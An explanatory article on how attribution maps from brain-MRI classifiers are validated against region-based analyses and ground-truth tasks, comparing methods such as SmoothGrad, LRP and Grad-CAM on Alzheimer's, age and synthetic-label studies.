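# Checking brain-classifier attribution maps against independent region-based analysis

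## Brain classifiers, attribution maps and region-based analysis

A brain classifier is a computer model that takes a brain scan and outputs a label, such as "Alzheimer's disease" or "healthy". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from scans that doctors have already labelled, without any indication of which parts of the brain matter. An attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, is an attempt to show which parts matter to the trained model. It is an image the same size as the scan that gives each point a score for its contribution to the model's output. Researchers usually print it as a colour overlay on the anatomy.

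Researchers make attribution maps to check that a classifier works for sensible reasons and, more ambitiously, to locate brain differences associated with a disease or trait. For the second purpose, a bright patch is weak evidence by itself. It may mark diseased tissue, but it may also result from a difference between scanners, an image-processing error, the edge of the image, or an artifact of the formula that produced the map. Researchers therefore compare the map with a region-based analysis, an ordinary statistical comparison of measured anatomy that doesn't use the classifier. A typical one compares patients with healthy controls on the volume of the hippocampus, a memory structure deep in the temporal lobe that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

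### One scan, from the scanner to a diagnosis

Structural MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) produces a three-dimensional picture of the anatomy inside the head. The picture is made up of voxels, small cubes about a millimetre across, each with one brightness value. In a T1-weighted scan, the usual kind for measuring anatomy, white matter is bright, grey matter is darker, and the fluid in and around the brain is nearly black.

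Researchers rarely feed raw scans straight into a network. In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022) prepared 502 scans in a fairly typical way. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large public-private data-sharing project, and about half were of patients. The software first corrected the gradual variation in brightness that a scanner leaves across an image. To remove the skull, it then warped 50 reference scans, on which people had outlined the brain by hand, onto each new scan and kept the voxels that most of the outlines marked as brain. Next it sorted these voxels into grey matter, white matter and fluid, and warped the result onto a standard brain, the MNI template, so that a given coordinate falls on roughly the same structure in everybody. Wang and colleagues kept only the grey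 matter and scaled each image by its own maximum brightness.

A person's scan never matches the template exactly. An atlas divides the standard brain into named regions. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) warn in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions* that a region's name on an aligned scan refers to where the atlas puts that region. The patient's own hippocampus, for example, may lie slightly elsewhere, and shrinkage from disease probably makes the mismatch worse.

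The prepared scan then enters a convolutional neural network. In the network that Böhle and colleagues trained, the first layer has eight filters, each a 3 × 3 × 3 block of weights. The network slides each filter across the whole scan, and at each position it multiplies the 27 weights by the 27 voxel values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a new volume, called a feature map, with high values where the local pattern resembles the filter. Networks of this kind usually set negative values to zero (ReLU), and a pooling step then shrinks the volume by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Three more rounds follow, with 16, 32 and 64 filters. Two fully connected layers then combine the results into one score for disease and one for health, and a softmax function converts these scores into values that add up to one.

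Training adjusts all the network's weights over many passes through the data until its outputs come close to the doctors' labels. This process did not single out the hippocampus. Böhle and colleagues divided their data by patient, so that no one's scans appeared in both the training and test sets, and the trained network classified 87.96% of the test scans correctly.

### Measuring anatomy without a classifier

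The older route starts from the hippocampus, or from whatever other structure the researcher suspects. The researcher picks one or more regions of interest (ROIs), usually from an atlas, measures each of them in every person, and compares the groups. For one region the comparison can be as simple as a regression:

volume = b₀ + b₁ × patient + b₂ × age + b₃ × sex + b₄ × head size + error

Here "patient" is 1 for patients and 0 for controls, so b₁ is the difference in volume between the groups after adjusting for the other three variables. The model must include age because it is a confound, a variable related to both the scan and the label. Older people have smaller hippocampi and more Alzheimer's disease, so a comparison that ignored age would mix the effect of age with that of the disease.

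Many researchers still regard tracing a region by hand as the gold standard, according to *Do Manual and Voxel-Based Morphometry Measure the Same?*, although it is slow, varies with the tracer, and requires choosing the regions in advance. Software now does most of this work. UK Biobank, a British health study with tens of thousands of brain scans, provides 139 regional grey-matter volumes. *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* (2025) used those volumes alongside gradient maps from networks that predicted age and sex. It correlated the volumes with both the networks' outputs and the true labels. Only the correlation with the true labels is independent of the networks, so only that correlation could serve as an outside check on a map.

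Voxel-based morphometry (VBM) runs the comparison at every voxel instead of in chosen regions. The software separates out the grey matter, warps it to a template, blurs it a little, and fits a regression like the one above at each voxel, as *Brain Atrophy Estimated from Structural Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes, with the same corrections for age, sex and head size. Warping a shrunken hippocampus to fit a standard one stretches it, which would erase the difference the test is meant to find. Most VBM studies therefore "modulate" the data by multiplying each voxel by a factor (the Jacobian determinant of the warp) that undoes the change in volume. If the warp doubles the size of a piece of tissue, modulation halves its values, so the total amount of grey matter stays the same as in the person's head. Without this step, as *Neuroanatomical correlates of psychopathology in antipsychotic-naïve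 schizophrenia* explains, the test compares the concentration of grey matter rather than its amount.

Testing every voxel can produce many false positives. If a brain has 500,000 grey-matter voxels and the disease affects none of them, about 25,000 will still look significant at the conventional 5% threshold. VBM therefore needs a much stricter threshold, or a rule that counts only large clusters.

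VBM is the natural comparison for an attribution map because both cover the whole brain voxel by voxel, but they measure different things. VBM tests each voxel separately for a tissue difference between the groups, while a network combines many voxels into non-linear features and uses them together to predict the label. Wang and colleagues state that, for the two maps to agree, one must assume that the disease affects only certain localised regions and that the network relies on a restricted set of relevant regions. Both assumptions are reasonable for Alzheimer's disease. They are much less safe for a condition with faint and scattered effects, and a mismatch would then not show which map was wrong.

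The results of the independent analysis also depend on how it is done, and they can be wrong. From the start, critics of voxel-based morphometry (VBM) suspected that a change in whole-brain size could look like a local effect. *Gray Matter Atrophy in Parkinson's Disease* also describes errors from voxels that straddle two tissues, and from a standard template that was based on young people and fits older people poorly. *The Heterogeneity in Retrieved Relations between the Personality Trait 'Harm Avoidance'* tested whether grey-matter volume is related to harm avoidance under many combinations of method, smoothing, regression model, atlas and correction, and the answer changed with these choices. A reference map, meaning the independent map of affected anatomy against which a researcher checks an attribution map, therefore comes from one of several possible analyses.

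### The case for and against choosing regions in advance

The main argument for choosing regions first is statistical power. Because whole-brain VBM might lack the power to detect small differences, *Neuroanatomy of Individual Differences in Language in Adult Males with Autism* also tested six spheres of 6 mm radius, each centred on the coordinates of an earlier finding. Under the crudest correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, each of six tests needs a p-value below about 0.008, while each of half a million tests needs one below 0.0000001. A real effect can have almost no chance of meeting the stricter threshold in a sample of ordinary size.

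The analysis leaves out everything outside the spheres. Regions chosen from the literature also tend to confirm the literature, especially because region-based studies often apply more lenient thresholds. *Nothing to see here*, a meta-analysis of personality and brain structure, excluded analyses of pre-selected regions for that reason. In *Interpreting predictive models in terms of anatomically labelled regions*, Schrouff lists further drawbacks of training a classifier on chosen regions: it requires an anatomical hypothesis, the number and size of the regions are arbitrary, and every extra region means another model and another comparison to correct for.

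A whole-brain classifier avoids these problems. Böhle and colleagues argue that expert measurements such as hippocampal volume usually capture only one part of a disease, and that a model given only those measurements cannot reveal anything unexpected. They picked out two patients whom the network had classified as having Alzheimer's disease with a score above 90%, and whose maps differed most. In one, the relevance lay mainly in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal area. In the other, it lay largely in frontal areas. An analysis restricted to the hippocampus would have revealed little about the second patient. However, the maps alone cannot show whether the difference reflects two forms of the disease or the instability of a network with a modest training set.

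A classifier trained on whole-brain images can go wrong in many more ways than one trained on regional volumes. Kohoutová, Heo and colleagues, in *Toward a unified framework for interpreting machine-learning models in neuroimaging*, point out that a whole-brain model may have around 100,000 strongly correlated inputs and only tens or hundreds of people to learn from. (Their figure refers to functional MRI, which records activity; an anatomical scan at full resolution has millions of voxels.) Many different sets of weights then fit the training data equally well, and each would give its own map. The network can also use anything in the image that differs between the groups, including the effects of head motion. A table of regional volumes can also be affected by head motion, but it leaves out the background, the image border and the remains of the skull.

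It is also hard to interpret the regions that an attribution map doesn't highlight. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that a classifier for Alzheimer's disease may reach its best performance using the medial temporal lobe alone. Other regions may be just as diseased but not highlighted, because the classifier didn't need to use them.

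A compromise, which Schrouff also describes, is to train the model on the whole brain and use the atlas only afterwards, to summarise the map by region. The model keeps the full pattern, and the reader gets anatomical names. The regional summary still depends on the atlas and is only as good as the voxel scores used to make it.

### How attribution methods score a voxel

Let x be a scan, xᵢ the brightness of voxel i, and S(x) the network's score for one class. Researchers generally take this score before the softmax, since the softmax output for "disease" can rise only because the score for "healthy" fell, which makes it harder to tell what counts as evidence for disease.

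**Gradient.** The oldest of these maps for deep networks comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

gᵢ = ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient at voxel i measures how fast the score S would change if that voxel became slightly brighter. In a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the size of each weight w shows how much its voxel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given scan, and the gradient gives that function's weights. Simonyan and colleagues mapped the absolute value of the gradient.

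Because the gradient is local, it can miss a feature whose effect on the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output of 1 is due entirely to the input.

**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced this to gradients that fluctuate sharply under changes to the image too small for a person to notice. Their remedy is to average:

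SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ gᵢ(x + noiseₖ)

To estimate the classifier's typical sensitivity around a scan, one makes n copies of it, adds random noise to each, computes their gradient maps, and averages the maps. On photographs, noise of 10 to 20% of the brightness range looked best, and using more than 50 copies changed the result little. These settings were judged by eye on everyday pictures and may not suit brain scans.

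**Input × Gradient.** The formula is as simple as the name:

xᵢ × gᵢ

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It therefore measures the input's contribution, whereas the gradient alone measures sensitivity. However, a pixel with the value zero always scores zero, even if the classifier depends on it, which Smilkov and colleagues illustrate with a black ball on a white background. In T1-weighted scans, the fluid that fills the space left by shrinking tissue is dark, and the whole background is normally zero after skull removal.

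**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues replace the single gradient with an average along a path. One picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", often a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the real scan:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example with the flat top, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in input gives 2 × ½ = 1, so the input now gets credit for the whole output. In general, the scores of all voxels add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. The method's weak point is the baseline, x′. A black image is an acceptable baseline for a photograph, but a black brain scan represents a person with no brain rather than a person without disease.

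**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed to share out the score itself. It starts at the output and passes backwards, layer by layer, each unit dividing its share among the units that fed it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance that unit j passes back. A unit that supplied 30% of the input to j receives 30% of j's relevance. In principle, the total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, all the way back to the voxels. Variants treat positive and negative contributions separately, and Böhle and colleagues preferred a setting that shows only the positive ones.

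They say that LRP answers "what speaks for AD in this particular patient?", whereas gradient methods show which voxels would change the outcome most. This distinction is helpful, but it doesn't really separate LRP from gradient methods. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic LRP rule gives exactly Input × Gradient when all the activations are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, and the bias terms are included. The variants of this rule set LRP apart, and they require choosing settings that can alter the map.

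**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps Aₖ of a late layer, normally the last convolutional one, and leave the voxels alone until the end:

αₖ = average over all positions u of ∂S / ∂Aₖ(u)

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAₖ )

The number αₖ measures how strongly feature k counts towards the class. The method adds up the feature maps, each weighted by its αₖ, discards negative values, and enlarges the result to the size of the scan. The maps look readable, but their smoothness comes from the enlargement. A network that halves each axis four times, as some brain classifiers do, ends with cells that each cover 16 × 16 × 16 voxels of the original scan. At one millimetre per voxel, each cell is wider than the hippocampus is thick.

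**Occlusion.** The last method needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered part of an image and ran the classifier again:

occlusion score of patch P = S(x) − S(x with P covered)

A large drop in the score means that the network relied on the tissue under the patch. Moving the patch over the whole scan gives the map. This method is the easiest of the seven to explain to a doctor, but Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues list its drawbacks. The map depends on the size of the patch and on what replaces the tissue. A brain with a grey cube in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because of the cube rather than the missing anatomy. The map may also miss evidence that sits in two places. If a network can diagnose from either hippocampus, its score will barely change when only one is covered.

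### Two voxels, two rankings

A toy model shows how far apart the formulas can land when nothing has gone wrong. Take a scan of two voxels, and a linear model whose score for "healthy" is

S(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

A patient has x₁ = 0.2, a dark voxel where tissue has thinned, and x₂ = 0.9, a bright, normal voxel. The score is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5.

| Method | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Largest in size |
|---|---|---|---|
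| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | Voxel 1 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.6 | 0.9 | Voxel 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.6 | 0.9 | Voxel 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, average healthy baseline | −0.9 | 0.1 | Voxel 1 |

The gradient ranks voxel 1 first because the model is three times as sensitive to it as to voxel 2. Input × Gradient ranks voxel 2 first because it contributes more to this patient's score. LRP would give the same values as Input × Gradient, 0.6 and 0.9, and so would occlusion that replaces a voxel with zero.

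For the last row, suppose that the average healthy person has the values 0.5 and 0.8, which give a score of 2.3. With that person as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives voxel 1 an attribution of 3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.9 and voxel 2 an attribution of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. These add up to −0.8, the difference between the patient's score of 1.5 and the baseline's 2.3. Voxel 1 again ranks first, but its attribution is now negative because its lost tissue accounts for the patient's low score. Someone looking for diseased tissue probably wants this last result. The plain gradient also ranks voxel 1 first, but it would do so for a healthy person too, since the gradient of a linear model does not depend on the scan.

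All four rows are correct. A comparison with a region-based analysis can therefore succeed or fail on the choice of formula alone.

### Three questions about a bright region

Conflicts between attribution methods are harder to dismiss when they occur in real networks. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate people's age from their scans, then mapped what drove its estimates in patients with multiple sclerosis and in matched controls. For the same network and scans, the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers in the middle of the brain, mattered more in patients than in controls according to LRP, but less according to SmoothGrad. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two results cannot both be true of the model, and that visual inspection cannot show which one to believe.

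Anyone interpreting a bright region in an attribution map first has to ask how faithful the map is, meaning how well it shows what the network actually uses. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how well the map fits what people already believe about the anatomy. A map that highlights the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease is plausible, but a poor method could produce it by luck or because it tends to highlight structures of that shape and contrast. Attribution methods differ widely in faithfulness on brain scans.

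A faithful map may still describe a model that has learned nothing useful. A network with millions of inputs can memorise accidental features of its training set, and a faithful map would then highlight those features. The basic test of whether the model uses real information about the label is whether it predicts correctly for people who were not in its training set. Böhle and colleagues therefore divided their scans by patient, because a network can score well by recognising the person when one person's scans are on both sides of the split.

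Even real information may have nothing to do with the disease under study. It could come from a confound such as age, or from an artefact, a pattern produced by scanning, processing, sampling or the attribution method. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues cite networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays but relied on the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, and made little use of the lungs. Kohoutová and colleagues suggest training a second model on the nuisance variable alone, such as head motion, to see whether it can predict the diagnosis or the first model's outputs. If it can, the first model may be relying on that variable.

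Their framework has three levels, for the model as a whole, its features and the biology, and these largely overlap with the questions above. Keeping the questions separate matters because a failure on one can look just like a failure on another. If a map highlights the edge of the brain, the method may draw edges whatever the network does, or the network may really depend on the edge. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test to distinguish errors of the method from errors of the model, so they turned to axioms. Siegel and colleagues instead use ground truth, in the form of a task built so that the researcher knows in advance where the predictive information lies.

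Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) describe such an edge in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They trained the same network design on ADNI scans with the skull left in and on the same scans with it removed. Average accuracy on people outside the training set was about 71% with the skull and 82% without it. Accuracy stayed between 78 and 82% when they reduced the skull-stripped images to black and white, which removes the fine shades of grey and white matter. The LRP maps highlighted the brain contours that skull removal had introduced.

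The map did well on faithfulness, and the black-and-white images provide evidence independent of LRP that the networks could classify by shape. The information they used was also real, because it worked on new people, but much of it seems to have come from an outline drawn by the skull-removal program. The map did poorly on biology, though perhaps not completely, because a shrinking brain changes its own outline, which may therefore reflect some true atrophy. Tinauer and colleagues refer only to "potentially unintended cues". Still, a researcher who took the bright rim for diseased cortex would have been at least partly mistaking an effect of the skull-removal program for disease.

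## Testing the attribution method where the right region is known

When an attribution map for a real diagnosis looks wrong, the researcher can't tell whether the attribution method failed or the network relies on something odd. Researchers can instead test the method on a task designed so that only one brain region contains the information needed to answer correctly. A network that does well on that task must be using that region, so a map that leaves it out is wrong. Researchers build such tasks either by making the label depend on one region of an ordinary scan or by adding an artificial lesion to the scan. Siegel and colleagues used labels that depend on one region, with scans from 45,760 people in UK Biobank.

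### A label that only one region can predict

The obvious label is the volume of a region, but a network can predict a region's volume without using that region, because brain measurements are correlated. Large heads contain large hippocampi, and older people tend to have small hippocampi and large ventricles. A network could therefore estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles, which are big, dark and easy to measure. If the map then highlighted the ventricles, it would be correct, but we couldn't tell whether the attribution method had failed or the network had used the ventricles.

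Siegel and colleagues therefore removed from each regional measure the part that other regions could predict. For the left hippocampus, the steps were:

1. Take 99 measures of subcortical structures (those beneath the cortex) for every participant, and delete all the hippocampal ones, on both sides.
2. Run a principal component analysis on the rest. This replaces many correlated measures with a list of uncorrelated components, ordered by how much of the variation between people each one captures. The leading components reflect things like overall brain size and general shrinkage.
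3. Regress the volume of the left hippocampus on the first k components.
4. Keep the residual, which is the person's actual volume minus the volume that the regression predicts, as the new label.

In symbols:

corrected volume = volume − (b₀ + b₁PC₁ + … + bₖPCₖ)

Someone with a positive value has a larger left hippocampus than the rest of their brain would suggest.

They did this for ten measures: the brightness of two deep structures (the pallidum and putamen), the volumes of the hippocampus, caudate, lateral ventricle and brain stem, the thickness of two folds of cortex, and the surface area of two more. For the cortical measures, they drew the components from a pool of 444. To choose k, they removed more and more components, mapped which voxels still correlated with the residual, and picked the number at which the correlations looked best confined to the target. They removed between 15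 and 75 components for subcortical measures and between 100 and 425 for cortical ones.

Choosing k by eye is subjective, as they acknowledge, and the correction worked better for some measures than for others. Among voxels that correlated significantly with the brightness of the pallidum, the share in or near it rose from 15% before the correction to 100% after. For the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a fold buried in the side of the brain, the share rose only from 7% to 52%.

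In a stricter check, the researchers set the target region to zero in every scan, trained new networks on these masked scans, and measured R², the share of the variation in the label that a network's predictions account for. R² fell from 0.74 to 0.00 for the pallidum. It also fell to 0.00 for six other measures, to 0.03 for the caudate and to 0.04 for the hippocampus. The exception was the brain stem, where R² fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so attribution outside the brain stem may be correct for that measure.

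The masked area included a margin around the target, given as 20 mm in the main methods text and 2 mm in the appendix. If the margin was 20 mm, the check doesn't rule out that tissue 10 mm from the target also carries information about the label.

There is a deeper limit too. The masking check shows that the network needs the target region, but not that it uses nothing else. Imagine that the size of the hippocampus is the sum of a local part, L, and a part G that it shares with the whole brain, while the rest of the brain reflects G alone. The corrected label is L, and a network can get it exactly right by computing

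hippocampus − rest of brain = (L + G) − G = L

Masking the hippocampus leaves only G, which is unrelated to L, so R² drops to zero and the label passes the check. Yet this network gives the rest of the brain as much weight as the hippocampus. The rest of the brain is a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the label but helps the network remove noise from a region that does. A faithful gradient map would put half of its attribution outside the supposedly right region.

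Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that suppressors are a technical detail of the model and that maps for biomedical use should prioritize regions directly related to the label. That is a reasonable goal, but it is different from faithfulness. Their reply is also hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that one can confidently treat any attribution outside the target as a failure of the method.

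### Artificial diseases, real lesions and age

Few diseases affect only one structure, so the next tasks involved more of the brain. Siegel and colleagues invented two diseases by combining corrected measures. A participant had the first if the surface area of the gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe, was above the 60th percentile and the volume of the caudate was at or below the 40th. The second combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. Siegel and colleagues excluded people between the two percentiles on either measure, leaving 7,407 patients and 21,839 controls for the first disease and similar numbers for the second.

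The networks reached accuracies of 83% and 80%, only modestly better than the roughly 75% that a model would score on both by always answering "healthy". The networks had learned something, but if a network has only partly learned a rule, a good map of it needn't cover both regions equally.

Another network predicted each person's total volume of white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that accumulate with age and vascular disease. An automatic program outlined the right region, which differs from person to person. The network's predictions had an R² of 0.93. (The paper's results section gives a range of 0.27 to 0.88 for all targets, but that range fits only the corrected measures.) Siegel and colleagues did not correct this label for proxies, so the network could have drawn on large ventricles, which often accompany such lesions. However, proxies alone would be very unlikely to produce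 so high an R².

The last task, predicting age, has no known right region. For each of 1,172 healthy people outside the training set, the researchers ranked 101 brain regions by attribution and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 structures that earlier research had linked to ageing. A random ranking would match about 17% of them. A method could pass this test of plausibility without being faithful.

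### Scoring a map against a known region

Before scoring, Siegel and colleagues took the absolute value of each attribution, smoothed the map slightly, and discarded everything below its 99th percentile. They also widened the anatomical targets by 2 mm because a structure's volume depends on where its boundary lies.

Their main score is relevance mass accuracy (RMA), the share of the total absolute attribution that falls inside the right region:

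RMA = Σ |Rᵢ| over voxels in the region / Σ |Rᵢ| over all voxels

If a map's attributions add up to 200 and 150 of that lies in the target region, the relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is 0.75. The chance level depends on the size of the target. A map spread evenly over the brain would score below 0.01 for a structure as small as the caudate, so even a modest RMA can be well above chance.

The **true positive rate** is the share of scans in which the map finds the target. Each atlas region's score was the 99th percentile of the attribution inside it, and a scan counted as a hit if the target was among the three highest-scoring regions. The test allowed three because the groove next to a target fold often scored high, and that groove may help define the fold's edge.

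The **false positive rate** is the share of scans with strong attribution more than 2 cm from the target, where "strong" means above the 99th percentile of the values within 2 cm of the target. A method can therefore have a perfect true positive rate and a very high false positive rate if its maps highlight both the target and distant regions.

The table below gives the printed results for eight of the corrected measures. The second column shows the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay in or near the target after the correction, as a rough guide to how well the correction worked. The LRP column shows the range over four common sets of propagation rules.

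| Target | Correlated voxels near target | Grad-CAM, true positives | SmoothGrad, true positives | LRP, false positives | SmoothGrad, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
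| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.60 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

SmoothGrad found the target in at least 99% of scans in every test, including the one on the short insular gyrus, where the network's own predictions were weak (R² = 0.27). Averaged over tasks, its RMA was significantly higher than that of every version of LRP and Grad-CAM (p < 0.00001). It also located the white matter lesions best, although it outlined individual people's lesions less sharply than single structures.

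Grad-CAM was inconsistent across regions. It found the caudate in 84% of scans but the adjacent putamen in almost none. Siegel and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier layers, which have finer resolution, because the coarseness of the maps seemed a likely cause. Moving back one group of layers raised the rate for the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered it for the caudate from 84% to 8%. With the two earliest groups, no rate exceeded 28%. They suspect that Grad-CAM depends on late layers representing whole objects built up from parts, such as a dog from ears and fur. A brain lesion is little more than a patch of voxels with abnormal brightness, so a network may not need to represent it that way.

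LRP's problem was extra highlights, often on both sides of the brain and far from the target. Some of these may be faithful, because LRP's rates were worst for the two thickness measures, where the correction worked least well, and SmoothGrad also had its worst rate for the postcentral gyrus. Faithfulness is less likely to explain the extra highlights for the hippocampus. Masking it removed nearly all the predictive information, yet LRP placed strong attribution more than 2 cm away in 41 to 72% of scans, while SmoothGrad never did so on the same network.

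These results raise concerns about the existing literature. In two reviews that Siegel and colleagues consulted, Grad-CAM and its variants were the most common methods in brain imaging, with 23 and 9 uses. LRP came next with 5 and 3, and SmoothGrad appeared once. Researchers also draw detailed anatomical conclusions from Grad-CAM maps. *Explainable 3D CNNs link regional and network level disruption in early Parkinson's*, for instance, derived scores for 414 brain areas from them. The areas it picked out may well be right, but Grad-CAM missed the putamen so completely in a controlled task that it is a poor basis for ranking brain areas.

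### Why the ranking reverses on photographs

Siegel and colleagues think LRP and Grad-CAM are popular despite this unreliability because researchers developed and tuned both methods on photographs. They ran the same methods on a two-dimensional version of their network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 7,769 hand-checkable object outlines as the right regions. This time, LRP and Grad-CAM had high RMA and SmoothGrad did comparatively poorly, which reversed the earlier order.

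They attribute the reversal to the images. Photographs contain distinct objects with sharp edges, while many brain structures have gradual boundaries and the differences of interest are faint. That is a good explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other differences between the tests. The photograph task was classification, whereas most of the brain tasks were regression, in which the network predicts a quantity. The team also kept only positive attributions for photographs but took absolute values for brain scans. And an object's outline only approximates the right region, since a network can recognise a boat partly by the water around it.

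The difference between classification and regression matters particularly for LRP. Several of its standard rules reduce or discard negative contributions when passing relevance back through the network. In a photograph, this helps to pick out the object that supports a class. When a network estimates a volume, however, evidence that the volume is small counts as much as evidence that it is large, so a rule that discards the negative evidence may produce a misleading map. Siegel and colleagues list this as one possible cause of LRP's failure. They also suspect that the rules shift relevance towards sharp boundaries between tissue and fluid, and that extremely bright or dark voxels inflate the relevance passing through them.

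The settings evidently account for part of the problem. In the paper's table, two of the four rule sets differ from the other two only in the first layer, where they share relevance equally among the voxels under a filter, regardless of brightness. This change lowered the false positive rate for all eight targets, though the rates are still bad. For the hippocampus, the rate fell from 0.68 to 0.41 with one pair of rule sets and from 0.72 to 0.44 with the other.

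The paper's title, which refers to "systematic failures", is harsher than its conclusion. Siegel and colleagues say they found no fundamental flaw in LRP, but that it needs rules adapted to brain scans. Their best evidence is the strong performance of Input × Gradient, which is equivalent to the most basic LRP rule. Passing relevance backwards therefore works on these networks, so the problem must lie in the more elaborate rules. They advise treating LRP maps made with default settings as provisional until someone adapts those rules.

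Later work on LRP fits this position. *EVO-LRP* (2025) warns that the method can give noisy or diffuse maps with off-the-shelf settings, and tunes the rules automatically. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that under certain rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance, although combining different rules across layers has given more faithful maps than any single rule. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) reports a positive result with another kind of brain data. It applied LRP to a transformer, a newer type of network, that classified electrical recordings from the scalp. Disrupting the input in order of its relevance changed the output about 15 times as much as disrupting it in random order. This was one model on one task, but it shows that LRP can identify what a network uses in a brain signal.

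### The ventricles in multiple sclerosis

These results help interpret the conflicting results that LRP and SmoothGrad gave for the ventricles of people with multiple sclerosis. Siegel and colleagues compared 142 patients with controls matched on factors including age, sex, education, income and genetic background. They kept only the attributions that raised a person's predicted age, and tested at each voxel whether these differed between the groups.

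The methods gave conflicting results for the patients' enlarged ventricles. According to LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back), the ventricles contributed more to predicted age in patients. This would mean that the network treated the damage as ageing, which is how researchers usually explain why such networks overestimate patients' ages. According to SmoothGrad, Input × Gradient and DeepLift, which compares a scan with a reference scan, the ventricles contributed less in patients. This would mean that the network had learned to discount changes caused by the disease. The same disagreement appeared in a second network trained from a different random start.

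Both results were statistically significant. The tests on corrected measures favour SmoothGrad and the methods that agree with it, especially as LRP tends to highlight the ventricles in tasks unrelated to them. But these tests don't settle the disagreement, because they measured whether a method finds a region, not whether it correctly shows that a region matters more in one group than in another. The team also scaled each map to its own 99th percentile, so "less" means less relative to the strongest attributions in the same person's map. If another region became more important in patients, the ventricles could appear less important even if the network treated them the same way.

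### Adding artificial lesions to scans

The older way to obtain a known region is to alter the image. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, took two-dimensional slices from the scans of about a thousand healthy young adults and added three to five white blobs to each. All the blobs in a slice were either round or irregular, and the network had to tell which. They measured roundness as

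compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

which is 1 for a circle. Round lesions scored above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

To score a map, they counted the pixels covered by lesions, took the same number of pixels with the highest attribution, and calculated the fraction of these that lay inside a lesion. If the lesions cover 400 pixels and 300 of the top 400 fall within them, the score is 0.75. They compared each method with an untrained network and with two edge filters, which mark abrupt changes in brightness. The edge filters are an important control because they can find a white blob on a grey background without any information about the label. If a method scores no better than they do, the test has shown only that it can find blobs. This matters because Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that attribution to a watermark on a photograph depended mostly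 on whether the watermark was visible and hardly at all on whether it was informative.

Most of the maps that Oliveira and colleagues made highlighted most of the lesions, though generally not all of them. The methods gave very different results for the same network, even on the 2,371 images that every network classified correctly. The maps also depended on how the network was pretrained. Networks pretrained to tell men's brain scans from women's gave maps that showed less background anatomy than networks pretrained on photographs, even though the latter were more accurate.

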